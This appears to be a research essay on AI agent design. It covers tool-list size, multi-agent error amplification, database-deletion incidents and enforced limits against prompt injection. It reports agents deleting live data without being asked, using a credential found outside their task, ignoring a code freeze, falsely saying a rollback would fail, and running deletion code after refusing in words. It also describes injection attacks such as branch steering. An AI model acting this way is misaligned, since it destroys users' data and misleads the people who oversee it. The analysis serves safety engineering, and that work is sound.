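A model usually learns about a tool from a description in its context. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical description at about 200 tokens, so a hundred tools take up about 20,000 tokens before the model reaches the request. The harness sends the list again with every call. In the *ComplexMCP* benchmark (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), descriptions of over 300 tools came to about 30,000 tokens. The average task took 12 model calls, so the model processed about 360,000 tokens of tool descriptions per task. Providers charge less for repeated text, but processing it still adds to the running time.

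A longer list of tools also makes wrong choices more likely, especially if it contains near-duplicates. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy. For example, two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions have similar descriptions, so a search may return the wrong one, or the model may pick the wrong one when the search returns both.

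Many harnesses search a large library first and show the model only the best matches. The agent then gets the right tool only if the search finds it, with probability $A$, and the model selects it from the list, with probability $S$:

$$P(\text{right tool}) = A \cdot S.$$

Shortening the list tends to raise $S$ and lower $A$. Repantis and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools, and 93.1% when a program chose the length of the list for each request and usually kept it shorter. But on a harder benchmark, the fixed list included the right tool for 64.7% of requests, compared with 61.9% for the variable-length list. The variable-length list did include the right tool in 17% of the cases where the search had ranked it sixth to twentieth, which a fixed list of five always misses.

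### Seventeen tools cut to two

People often cite a small test by Vercel to argue for short tool lists. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes an internal agent that answers employees' questions by querying company data. The code for the old version lists 17 tools, although Zhang and colleagues report 15. The new version had two, one for running any shell command in an isolated environment and one for running database queries. The success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and the average time fell from 275 seconds to 77.

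Vercel tested five questions, so the rise in success is only one more correct answer. If both versions had a true success rate of 90%, the new one would still outscore the old one in about 27% of such tests. The speed gain is more convincing. One question took the old agent 724 seconds, but even excluding that question, the new agent was 2.6 times as fast on average.

The test also doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer tools. Vercel removed elaborate prompts, checks and retrieval code at the same time, and gave the agent direct access to the files that document the data. Vercel says the change worked only because those files were already clear and well organized. Removing tools didn't reduce the agent's authority either, since a tool that runs any shell command can do far more than most specialized tools.

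Another test shows how an extra tool can help. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal had agents answer questions about a collection of software issues and proposed code changes. An agent that queried a database got every answer right, while one that searched the same data with shell commands got 53%. Some of that gap came from slow commands and mistakes in the answer key, and it narrowed considerably once the testers fixed them. After that, an agent with both tools consistently scored 100%, while the database agent was occasionally wrong. The agent with both tools often checked its database results against the files, which took about twice as many tokens but gave it a separate way to catch mistakes.

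### Long lists under controlled conditions

*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) varied only the number of tools the model could see. It tested 21 combinations of model and settings on simulated office tasks involving accounts, email, files and calendars. The necessary tools were always on the list. Going from 8 tools to 128 lowered the success rate by 17.5 percentage points. The loss was 12.3 points when the harness removed the irrelevant tools after the agent's first call to a relevant one. The harness could identify the irrelevant tools only because it had the answer key.

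Most of this loss came from the harness's limit on response length rather than from confusion about tools. The harness cut off any response that reached 1,024 tokens and ended the run, which happened in 1.6% of runs with 8 tools and 13.6% with 128. In the eight of 21 combinations that never hit the limit, the longer list changed success by less than three points in either direction. In the six that hit it most, raising the limit to 16 times its original size reduced the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7.

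The instructions told the models how to recognize the relevant tools, so the experiment is a better test of how models handle a long list than of how they choose between similar tools. Finding the right tools by search was a bigger problem. When a simple text search picked 16 tools from a catalog of 2,048, the list included every required tool for only 19% of tasks. A search that first picked the right group of tools raised this to 78%.

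How much a long list of tools hurts also depends on the model. In *InData* (2025), a benchmark of data analysis, large models did better with all 100 tools than with only the ones each question needed, while smaller models did worse. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) reports that giving the same tools to two computer-use agents helped the one with a reasoning model and harmed the one without. The agent without one invented tool names and wrongly declared success on 33% of tasks, compared with 22% for the other. In a small test in *GatewayBench* (2026), GPT-5.1's success rate barely changed as the number of irrelevant tools rose from 158 to 358.

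The evidence here favors the capability view. Better models can handle tool lists that would have been too long for older ones, as long as the harness leaves enough room for their responses.

### From one agent to several

Teams of agents can fail in ways that a single agent cannot. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 types of failure in three groups: unclear specifications of the task or of each agent's role, agents misunderstanding one another or working at cross purposes, and poor verification of the work. This list is useful for diagnosis, but it cannot show whether one agent would have done better.

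Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison. Their study, first released in December 2025 and later expanded, covers 260 configurations, each combining a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with one of six benchmarks and one of five architectures:

- A single agent does all the work.
- Independent agents, usually three, work without communicating, and the system combines their outputs.
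- In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns work to the other agents and checks what they return.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debate with one another until they reach a joint answer.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents exchange some messages directly.

Every architecture had the same tools and task prompts, and a matched computing budget. The table shows how the success rates of two kinds of team differed from the single agent's.

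| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
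| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

On Finance Agent, a centralized team succeeded on 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On PlanCraft, a team of independent agents succeeded on 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. Across all the benchmarks and types of team, the average relative change was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to how well the work divides. One agent can study a company's news while another reads its regulatory filings and a third assesses its operations, and the orchestrator can combine the findings. In PlanCraft, every action changes the inventory on which the next action depends, so the agents spend their effort keeping track of one another's changes. The maintenance agent could let one helper read logs while another inspects the storage, but three helpers moving the same backup would interfere with one another.

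The matched budget makes the comparison fair, but it also leaves each agent in a team less room to reason. A company that spends more might see better results. An agent with a narrow job may also help more than another general-purpose agent. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which adding an agent that only searched code raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across several models, with the rest of the harness unchanged.

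### How firm the 45% threshold is

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Both kinds of team in the table did worse than a single agent on all three benchmarks above that level. The rule isn't strict, since decentralized teams gained 5.7% on Workbench. Extra agents don't always help below 45% either, as only the Finance Agent benchmark showed large gains for every kind of team.

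The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. All the data come from six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark are not independent. After a correction for this, the regression term for whether extra agents help less as the single agent improves has a p-value of 0.105. Kim and colleagues report a p-value of 0.004 for the threshold effect, but that value belongs to a different term, which shows that tasks that are easier for a single agent tend to be easier for every architecture. The threshold did hold in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though with only 20 tasks in each. The threshold is a sensible rule of thumb, but it could easily be wrong for a particular job.

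Their full model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in success among configurations it was not fitted to (cross-validated $R^2$ = 0.373). A model that uses only the LLM's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of how agents coordinate add very little. The full model correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer LLMs on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted for all three that the hybrid team would do best.

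### What "17.2 times" measures

The study reports error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized teams. The 17.2 figure cannot mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent in this study.

Kim and colleagues define two measures. The task-level measure is the ratio of failure rates:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}.$$

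Overall, single agents failed 53.4% of the time. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often, and centralized teams failed 1.01 times as often as single agents. The highest possible ratio is 1.87, for a team that failed every task.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the second measure, which Kim and colleagues calculate from the tokens in records of the agents' runs. It measures errors during the work, not failed tasks, and they apply one value per architecture to all six benchmarks. The measure ranks the architectures plausibly, with 7.8 for decentralized teams and 5.1 for hybrid ones. But by another of their measures, teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "4.4 times". In the regression, the main effect of amplification on success was indistinguishable from zero.

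A simple bound shows how much amplification to expect from dividing a job. Suppose five workers each do a necessary part, each fails 10% of the time, and their failures are independent. The whole job fails with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 41\%.$$

If a checker catches and repairs three quarters of the errors, each of the five parts fails 2.5% of the time, and the job fails with probability $1 - 0.975^5$, or about 12%. Dividing by one worker's 10% failure rate gives an amplification of 1.2, compared with 4.1 without the checker. With $n$ workers the ratio cannot exceed $n$, because the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual chances. A ratio of 17.2 would therefore need at least 18 workers, but the independent teams usually had three. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives an error-amplification theorem from how agents are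 connected, but claims only that its predictions agree qualitatively with published results.

The bound applies when the agents divide the work. If all five workers instead do the same job and the majority answer wins, the team fails only 0.9% of the time. That figure also assumes that the workers fail independently. If they always make the same mistakes, the team fails 10% of the time, as a single worker does. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models may fail on the same inputs, and that agents can reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. A checker built on the workers' own model may therefore catch far fewer than three quarters of their errors.

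### A million steps without an error

Dividing a task among many model calls can work very well under the right conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call chose one move. For every move, the system kept asking for answers until one led by a set number of votes. It discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, such as the wrong format.

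Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, the votes are independent, and an answer wins when it leads by $k$. Even if all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p$ at 99% and no voting, the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is effectively zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%, using about four calls per move. Voting can therefore make up for an unreliable model with far fewer calls than the length of the task would suggest.

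Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than the wrong one at every step. If the model is right only 40% of the time on some move, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the chance of choosing the right answer to 16%, and one such move can ruin the whole run. Someone also has to know how to divide the task into steps small enough for a fresh model call to solve from the current state alone. For the Towers of Hanoi, a known strategy determines every move. The system must also be able to tell when two answers are the same, and no answer may take effect until the vote is over.

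The maintenance agent could meet the last condition by voting on proposed commands before running any. It would have more trouble meeting the others. Nobody can list the steps of an unknown repair in advance, two good repairs may look different, and five calls that read the same misleading log may agree on the wrong diagnosis. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2026 study of ten leading agents in which neither reasoning longer nor choosing among several attempts reliably improved results, partly because the agents could not tell which attempt had succeeded.

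### When an addition pays

Suppose an agent succeeds on a share $s$ of its tasks. An addition turns a share $g$ of its failures into successes and a share $l$ of its successes into failures. The addition raises the success rate if $(1-s)g > sl$, or equivalently if

$$s < \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

This is a reason to expect a threshold like the one Kim and colleagues report, but also to doubt that it would be 45% everywhere. If a team fixes failures at 0.82 times the rate it breaks successes, the threshold is 45%. If it fixes them at three times that rate, the threshold is 75%. The same formula applies to plans and tools. When an agent already succeeds 90% of the time, an addition must fix failures at more than nine times the rate it breaks successes to help. So, as with the fixed checklist, an addition that helped last year's agent can harm this year's if the newer agent succeeds more often.

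To estimate $g$ and $l$, engineers would run the same tasks many times with and without the addition. One run of each is not enough. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which changing the harness flipped as many results as running the agent again. A fair test of a team would give the single agent the same total budget as the team, and a fair test of a tool list would leave enough room for long responses. To test replanning, engineers could start a random half of the runs with a wrong diagnosis and record how often agents abandon good plans and how often they abandon bad ones.

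Engineers should also compare each addition with switching to another model. Xu and colleagues made this comparison for several repairs for overloaded agents, and only two of the repairs led to higher success than switching to any of the other available models.

Success rates don't measure how bad the new failures are. If breaking a run does ten times as much harm as fixing one does good, an addition helps the agent with 90% success only if the share of failures it fixes is more than 90 times the share of successes it breaks.

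## How tool access turns a small error into a large loss

The harm depends on both the agent's mistake and what the agent can reach, so a company can avoid large losses by using an agent that errs less often or by giving its agent less authority. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) blames the authority given to the agent, calling such disasters "tool failures" and not really agent failures. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database tools and stands to gain if readers agree.

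### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it met a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details were wrong. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. This required an API token, a key that lets a program give Railway instructions, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete live storage. Railway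 carried out the agent's single request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which were stored in the same volume.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had records of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails.

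A different limit could have prevented the loss at each step.

| Step | Limit that would have stopped it | Who could have set it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent responds to a login error by deciding to delete storage | A list of actions allowed for this task, with everything else going to a person | PocketOS or Cursor |
| It looks through other files and finds a token | Access only to the files the task needs, with keys kept elsewhere | PocketOS or Cursor |
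| The token works on live storage | A token that covers only the test environment, or only domains | PocketOS or Railway |
| The agent assumes that the deletion will affect only the test environment | A check of which services use the volume before the request runs | Cursor or Railway |
| Railway deletes the volume at once | A delay, or a confirmation that an agent cannot supply | Railway |
| The backups disappear with the data | A recent copy in another place, under another key | PocketOS or Railway |

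Any one of these would have been enough, though with the last, PocketOS would still have lost whatever data it had added since the copy. So would a better decision by the model at the first step. The loss required both a bad decision and a clear path to the live data, so this incident alone doesn't show which matters more.

The agent also had written rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway is not a git command, so the deletion violated the rule's purpose but not its wording. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Its explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterward, in answer to a question that presumed it was at fault.

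### Where the accounts conflict

Crane wrote the post while the data were still missing. A few days later, Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which says that the company recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both sides confirmed it. PocketOS was therefore without its data for about three days.

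The two accounts differ about the backups. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer. Both could be right if Railway had a recent backup but PocketOS had none that it could restore itself. Any such backup was little help on the Saturday, because more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

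Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane says every token gives full control of the account. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project or a single environment within it, but admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious when users created a token. A token limited to the test environment would have protected the live database, but Crane needed a token to manage domains, and that token might well have had to work on the live environment. Apart from a login system for third-party apps, Abdelwahab describes no token that permits some operations and forbids others, so a project token might have allowed the same deletion.

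The agent used what Abdelwahab calls a "legacy endpoint", which had no delay, although deletions from Railway's dashboard took effect only after 48 hours. Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee told the customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. PocketOS lost its database eleven days after that volume was deleted.

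Railway then added the 48-hour delay to API deletions, according to Abdelwahab and a reply in sungkhum's support thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* But in June, whoszsubham (2026) asked for help in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* after deleting a live project from the command line. An unsigned reply, apparently from Railway, said that command-line and API deletions still "take effect immediately and permanently". Perhaps the April change covered requests to delete a volume but not requests to delete a whole project containing one. If so, an agent could still cause a permanent loss by deleting the project instead of the volume.

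The delay also doesn't protect data that an agent deletes from inside a database. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway distinguished this kind of loss from the PocketOS case, where a whole volume was deleted and Railway's own safeguards covered the deletion. If the maintenance agent had a password for the live database, it could empty every table without deleting the volume.

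### An instruction that did not hold

The PocketOS agent had to find a key before it could do any damage, but in July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit already had the access it needed. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing, and by SaaStr's count had given it eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

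Unknown to SaaStr, the app's test and live versions shared one database, so every experiment could alter live data. The freeze existed only in the conversation, like the engineer's remark about the March archive before anyone turns it into a rule for the gate.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr attributes the false statement partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, SaaStr might have given up on data that it could still restore. After a serious error, someone should therefore check what is recoverable without relying on the agent that made the error.

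Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and restricting the agent to the test databases by default. It also planned a mode in which the agent can only discuss changes. These measures limit what the agent can do and would work without changing the model. SaaStr notes that they still didn't let users enforce a code freeze.

An agent's access is harder to restrict when its task involves changing valuable files. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Claude had deleted a year of constitutional law notes and the current syllabus of William Baude, a professor at the University of Chicago. An agent can't renumber pages without permission to change the documents. A rule against deleting files might have helped, but an agent can also ruin a document by overwriting it. Baude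 recovered the files through Dropbox. For jobs like this one, being able to restore old versions may protect files better than any restriction on access.

### Refusing in words and then acting

Lemkin's instruction had no direct effect on the agent's tools, and a model's own refusal may have none either. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each agent had up to ten turns to read and write files and run Python code. The test software flagged dangerous code but did not block it, so the researchers could see what the agents would attempt.

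The agent's four tasks were to change a patient's place on a waiting list to save a child, inflate a company's profit to save jobs, delete a patient's record "just for fun", and calculate an average profit. Yu, Carroll and Bentley expected it to refuse the first three without making any tool calls.

Six of the seven models refused in words to delete the patient's record, but four of them then used tools anyway. In one run, the agent called the deletion unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times, and then wrote code to remove the record. The other three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took no action, although one had not refused in words.

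The scoring counts any tool call on this task as a failure, so a model that only opened the file scored the same as one that tried to delete the record. Each model also attempted the task only once. The result illustrates one way agents can fail but gives little evidence of how often they do. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a refusal is only text, and the loop continues unless the harness is built to stop when a model refuses.

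In the same experiment, the researchers found livelock, which they defined as three or more identical tool calls in a row, in 9 of the 28 runs in which agents started work without first reflecting on the ethics of the request. Eight were on tasks the agent should have refused. The ninth was on the harmless task, where Llama-3.1 worked out the correct average and then kept rereading the file and repeating the calculation until its turns ran out. That loop wasted only computing time, but an agent that kept repeating a payment after finishing its task would lose money with every call.

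### Ten errors or forty

Suppose the maintenance agent takes 1,000 actions a month under an engineer's supervision and gets 1% of them wrong, making 10 errors. The company then installs a better model, which gets only 0.2% of actions wrong, and lets it work unsupervised, so that it takes 20,000 actions a month. It now makes 40 errors a month, four times as many as before, even though each action is one-fifth as likely to be wrong.

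What those errors cost depends on how many of them can reach an irreversible action. Let $N$ be the number of actions, $e$ the error rate, and $r$ the share of errors that end in irreversible damage. The expected number of irreversible errors is

$$N \cdot e \cdot r.$$

The table assumes that errors are independent.

| Share $r$ | Supervised: expected number | Chance of at least one | Unsupervised: expected number | Chance of at least one |
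|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 63% | 4 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.04 | 4% |

With the same access, the unsupervised agent is more dangerous in every row. But an unsupervised agent with $r$ at 1% is safer than a supervised one with $r$ at 10%. By this calculation, the company can remove supervision without changing the risk if it also cuts $r$ to a quarter of its old value. The true threshold is lower, because the engineer would catch some of the supervised agent's errors before they did harm.

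The unsupervised agent also does twenty times as much work. If people with the same access took the other 19,000 actions instead, and got more than 0.2% of them wrong, the company would have more accidents without the agent.

To include the size of the loss, suppose an ordinary error costs \$50 to put right and an irreversible one costs \$100,000. With $r$ at 1%, the unsupervised agent's expected monthly loss is

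$$40 \times (0.99 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 100{,}000) = \$41{,}980.$$

About 95% of this loss comes from one error in a hundred. Cutting $r$ to 0.1% reduces the loss to about \$6,000. Cutting the error rate by the same factor of ten reduces it to about \$4,200, because that also removes ordinary errors. Limiting authority therefore doesn't reduce the loss more than a better model would, but a company can often replace a key that has too many permissions in an afternoon, while it has to wait for someone else to build a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

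The calculation treats $e$ and $r$ as separate, but a change of model could affect both. The PocketOS agent reached the live volume only because it could search for a key and write a working request to Railway. A weaker agent might have stopped at the login error. Greater skill could lower the error rate but raise the share of errors that do serious damage. It could also lower both if the model learns to check more carefully before deleting anything.

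### Whether newer models make fewer severe errors

The best argument for relying on better models is that severe errors may become rarer faster than companies widen their agents' access. Losses would then fall even if no company reduced any agent's permissions. In the Princeton study, the newest models did break fewer rules than older ones.

Crane expected to hear that PocketOS should have used a better model, and replied that it was already using the best one on sale. That was true at the time, but similar reports have continued with later models. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Such a report shows that a newer model can still make this error, though newer models may make it far less often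 than older ones.

Benchmarks of the usual size can't measure such a low rate. The Princeton study's airline tasks, for example, gave only 130 runs per model. Even if a model committed no severe violations in 130 independent runs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%, since a model with that rate would complete 130 runs without a severe violation about one time in twenty. A company that used the agent for 1,000 jobs a month could then expect up to 23 severe violations a month.

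### Why lists of incidents do not give rates

Records of real deployments cover far more runs than a benchmark, but the public ones have other gaps. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security software company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. The list is useful for finding cases to investigate, but not for estimating how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many actions the agents took in the same period or how many victims didn't report the damage. For the same reason, a growing list wouldn't show that agents were becoming more dangerous. If the number of reports tripled in a year while agents took ten times as many actions, the rate of reported damage per action would have fallen by 70%.

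Many entries are also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season of a Swedish competition show in October 2026, but the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", not AI. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* repeats another outlet's report that an agent rebuilding a test environment followed links out of the test folder into live files and deleted about 48,000 of them in under two minutes. A dry run can reveal this kind of mistake.

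In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reports that Railway's own agent deleted a database volume after being asked to analyse a connection error. But Abdelwahab says that this agent shows the user every destructive operation for review. The thread has no replies, so it does not establish what happened. Even for the well-known Replit case, the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page uses the word "reportedly" throughout.

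Even with better reporting, a list of deletions would always seem to support Madden's view that the tools were at fault and the opposite view equally well, because every agent on it had the authority to delete something and also made a mistake. The list would also leave out cases where a narrow key stopped a bad deletion, since nobody writes news stories about them, and those cases would show how much the key helped.

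Cloud providers such as Railway could collect the necessary data by recording, for each deletion request, whether an agent or a person sent it, which model the agent used, what the token allowed, and whether the customer later cancelled the deletion. With a 48-hour delay, cancelled deletions give a rough count of mistakes, including those that did no lasting harm. Providers could then compare older and newer models using the same kind of token, and narrow and broad tokens used by the same model. Deletions by people would serve as a baseline, since people also delete live projects by accident.

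Railway's change in April offers a simpler test. If authority matters most, permanent losses per million agent deletions should have dropped sharply that week, even if agents made as many mistakes as before. If the model matters most, customers should cancel a smaller share of deletions with each new model generation, even where the tokens stay the same.

Careful customers may choose both narrow tokens and newer models, which would make each look more effective than it is. Railway could avoid this by randomly choosing each new customer's default token type. It would also need a way to identify agents, because its API could not distinguish the request that deleted the PocketOS database from one sent by any other program.

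## How well enforced limits work and what they cost

Railway's 48-hour delay covers one kind of deletion at one provider. Researchers have built more general systems that check or confine everything an agent does, and measured both the harm these systems prevent and the tasks they keep agents from finishing.

Most of the tests use indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. A limit that blocks payments to unknown accounts works the same way whether the attempted payment results from an attack or from the agent's own misreading. But an attack's success rate doesn't measure how many ordinary mistakes the limit would prevent.

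### A rule for each danger

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for rules that software checks while an agent runs. This is a complete rule:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent transfers money, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not (the exclamation mark means "not"), the software pauses and asks the user. Other rules can stop the run, carry out a predefined action or make a language model reconsider. Somebody has to program the check, which here needs an up-to-date list of family members.

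In one experiment, an agent controlled a household robot. One rule let it pour liquid only onto items on an approved list, such as houseplants. That rule covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks, and twelve rules covered them all. Without rules, the agent carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took about a millisecond, in runs that averaged ten seconds.

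The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the benchmark, so the result shows that rules work against dangers somebody has anticipated.

The researchers also gave a coding agent 750 risky requests. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. Another 58 came from two categories in which the code did not contain the requested flaw. Without those, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. The researchers read the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless. Every request was risky, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

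### A sequence the rule misses

The transfer rule checks only who receives the money. An agent that sends $100 to the user's son fifty times passes the check every time and may empty the account. A cap on each transfer wouldn't fix this. *Trident* (2026), which describes a newer defense, gives an example in which several payments each stay within a cap but together exceed it. Similarly, a limit of 50 gigabytes per deletion would let the maintenance agent delete a 300-gigabyte folder in six requests.

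The remedy is to make rules depend on earlier actions. An AgentSpec test can read the whole run so far, so an engineer could make it count previous transfers. Trident writes each policy as a finite automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. A payment can move the automaton to a state that allows no second payment. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks plans using temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events.

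All three approaches require someone to identify the forbidden sequence in advance. A counter that covers only one run also excludes actions in other runs, so if ten agents may each make one payment, ten payments can still leave the account.

### Permissions drafted for each job

Because writing a rule for every danger takes a lot of work, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every tool call unless a rule allows it. A language model drafts the rules for each job from the user's request.

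Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's latest email says. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes permission to read messages and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model narrows the Slack permission to that account. If one of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, no rule allows the agent to follow it.

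Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. Before a new policy $P'$ takes effect, a program called a solver checks whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

If so, the update only removes permissions, and the system applies it automatically. Otherwise, the update needs approval.

Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both. In these tests, the system automatically approved every policy update that widened the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo did so, and no attacks succeeded when a careful reviewer checked them.

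On ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled the legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing which tools to trust. Their method also needs tools with specific purposes. If the maintenance agent's only tool runs any shell command, the rules have to cover every way to write a deletion.

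### Plans fixed before the data arrive

A hidden instruction cannot change a plan that the agent has already fixed. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a similar design that uses two language models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes them as a privileged model that can use tools but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model that reads the data but has no tools.

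CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this design. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever it needs information from an email or a file. *CaMeLoT* describes how the interpreter also labels every value with its source and who may read it. A policy checks those labels before each tool call.

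For example, an engineer might ask an agent to send a summary of last night's backup log to whoever is on call. The program would look up that person's address in the staff directory, summarize the log and send the summary. If the log contains a request for the company's passwords, that request cannot add a step to the program.

An attacker's text could still affect a choice that the program already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. For example, if the program deletes old exports whenever the log shows a full disk, an attacker can trigger the deletion by putting a false report in the log.

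A related system, FIDES, plans one action at a time and labels the text the planner has read. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes the two properties such labels track as confidentiality, which concerns where sensitive data may go, and integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data may influence an action. When the planner reads untrusted text, the label on its whole context changes, and FIDES may then block actions that require trusted input. FIDES can avoid this by hiding the text from the planner and letting an isolated model answer questions about it.

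FIDES can also let an answer pass a policy check if it has few possible values, such as yes or no, because such an answer carries little influence. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), this option was off in FIDES's own evaluation. Trident develops the idea into a budget.

### Measuring influence in bits

Trident uses three models. A planner chooses actions without reading untrusted text, a second model reads that text but has no permissions, and a third writes the policies. The planner can send the second model questions whose possible answers are fixed in advance. An answer with $n$ possible values counts as $\log_2 n$ bits, so the answer to "does this email contain an invoice?" counts as one bit and the answer to "which of our three vendors sent it?" counts as about 1.58.

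Let $\beta$ be the budget for such answers and $\sigma$ the budget for signals that an action succeeded or failed. If everything except the attacker's text stays the same, the attacker can choose among at most

$$2^{\beta+\sigma}$$

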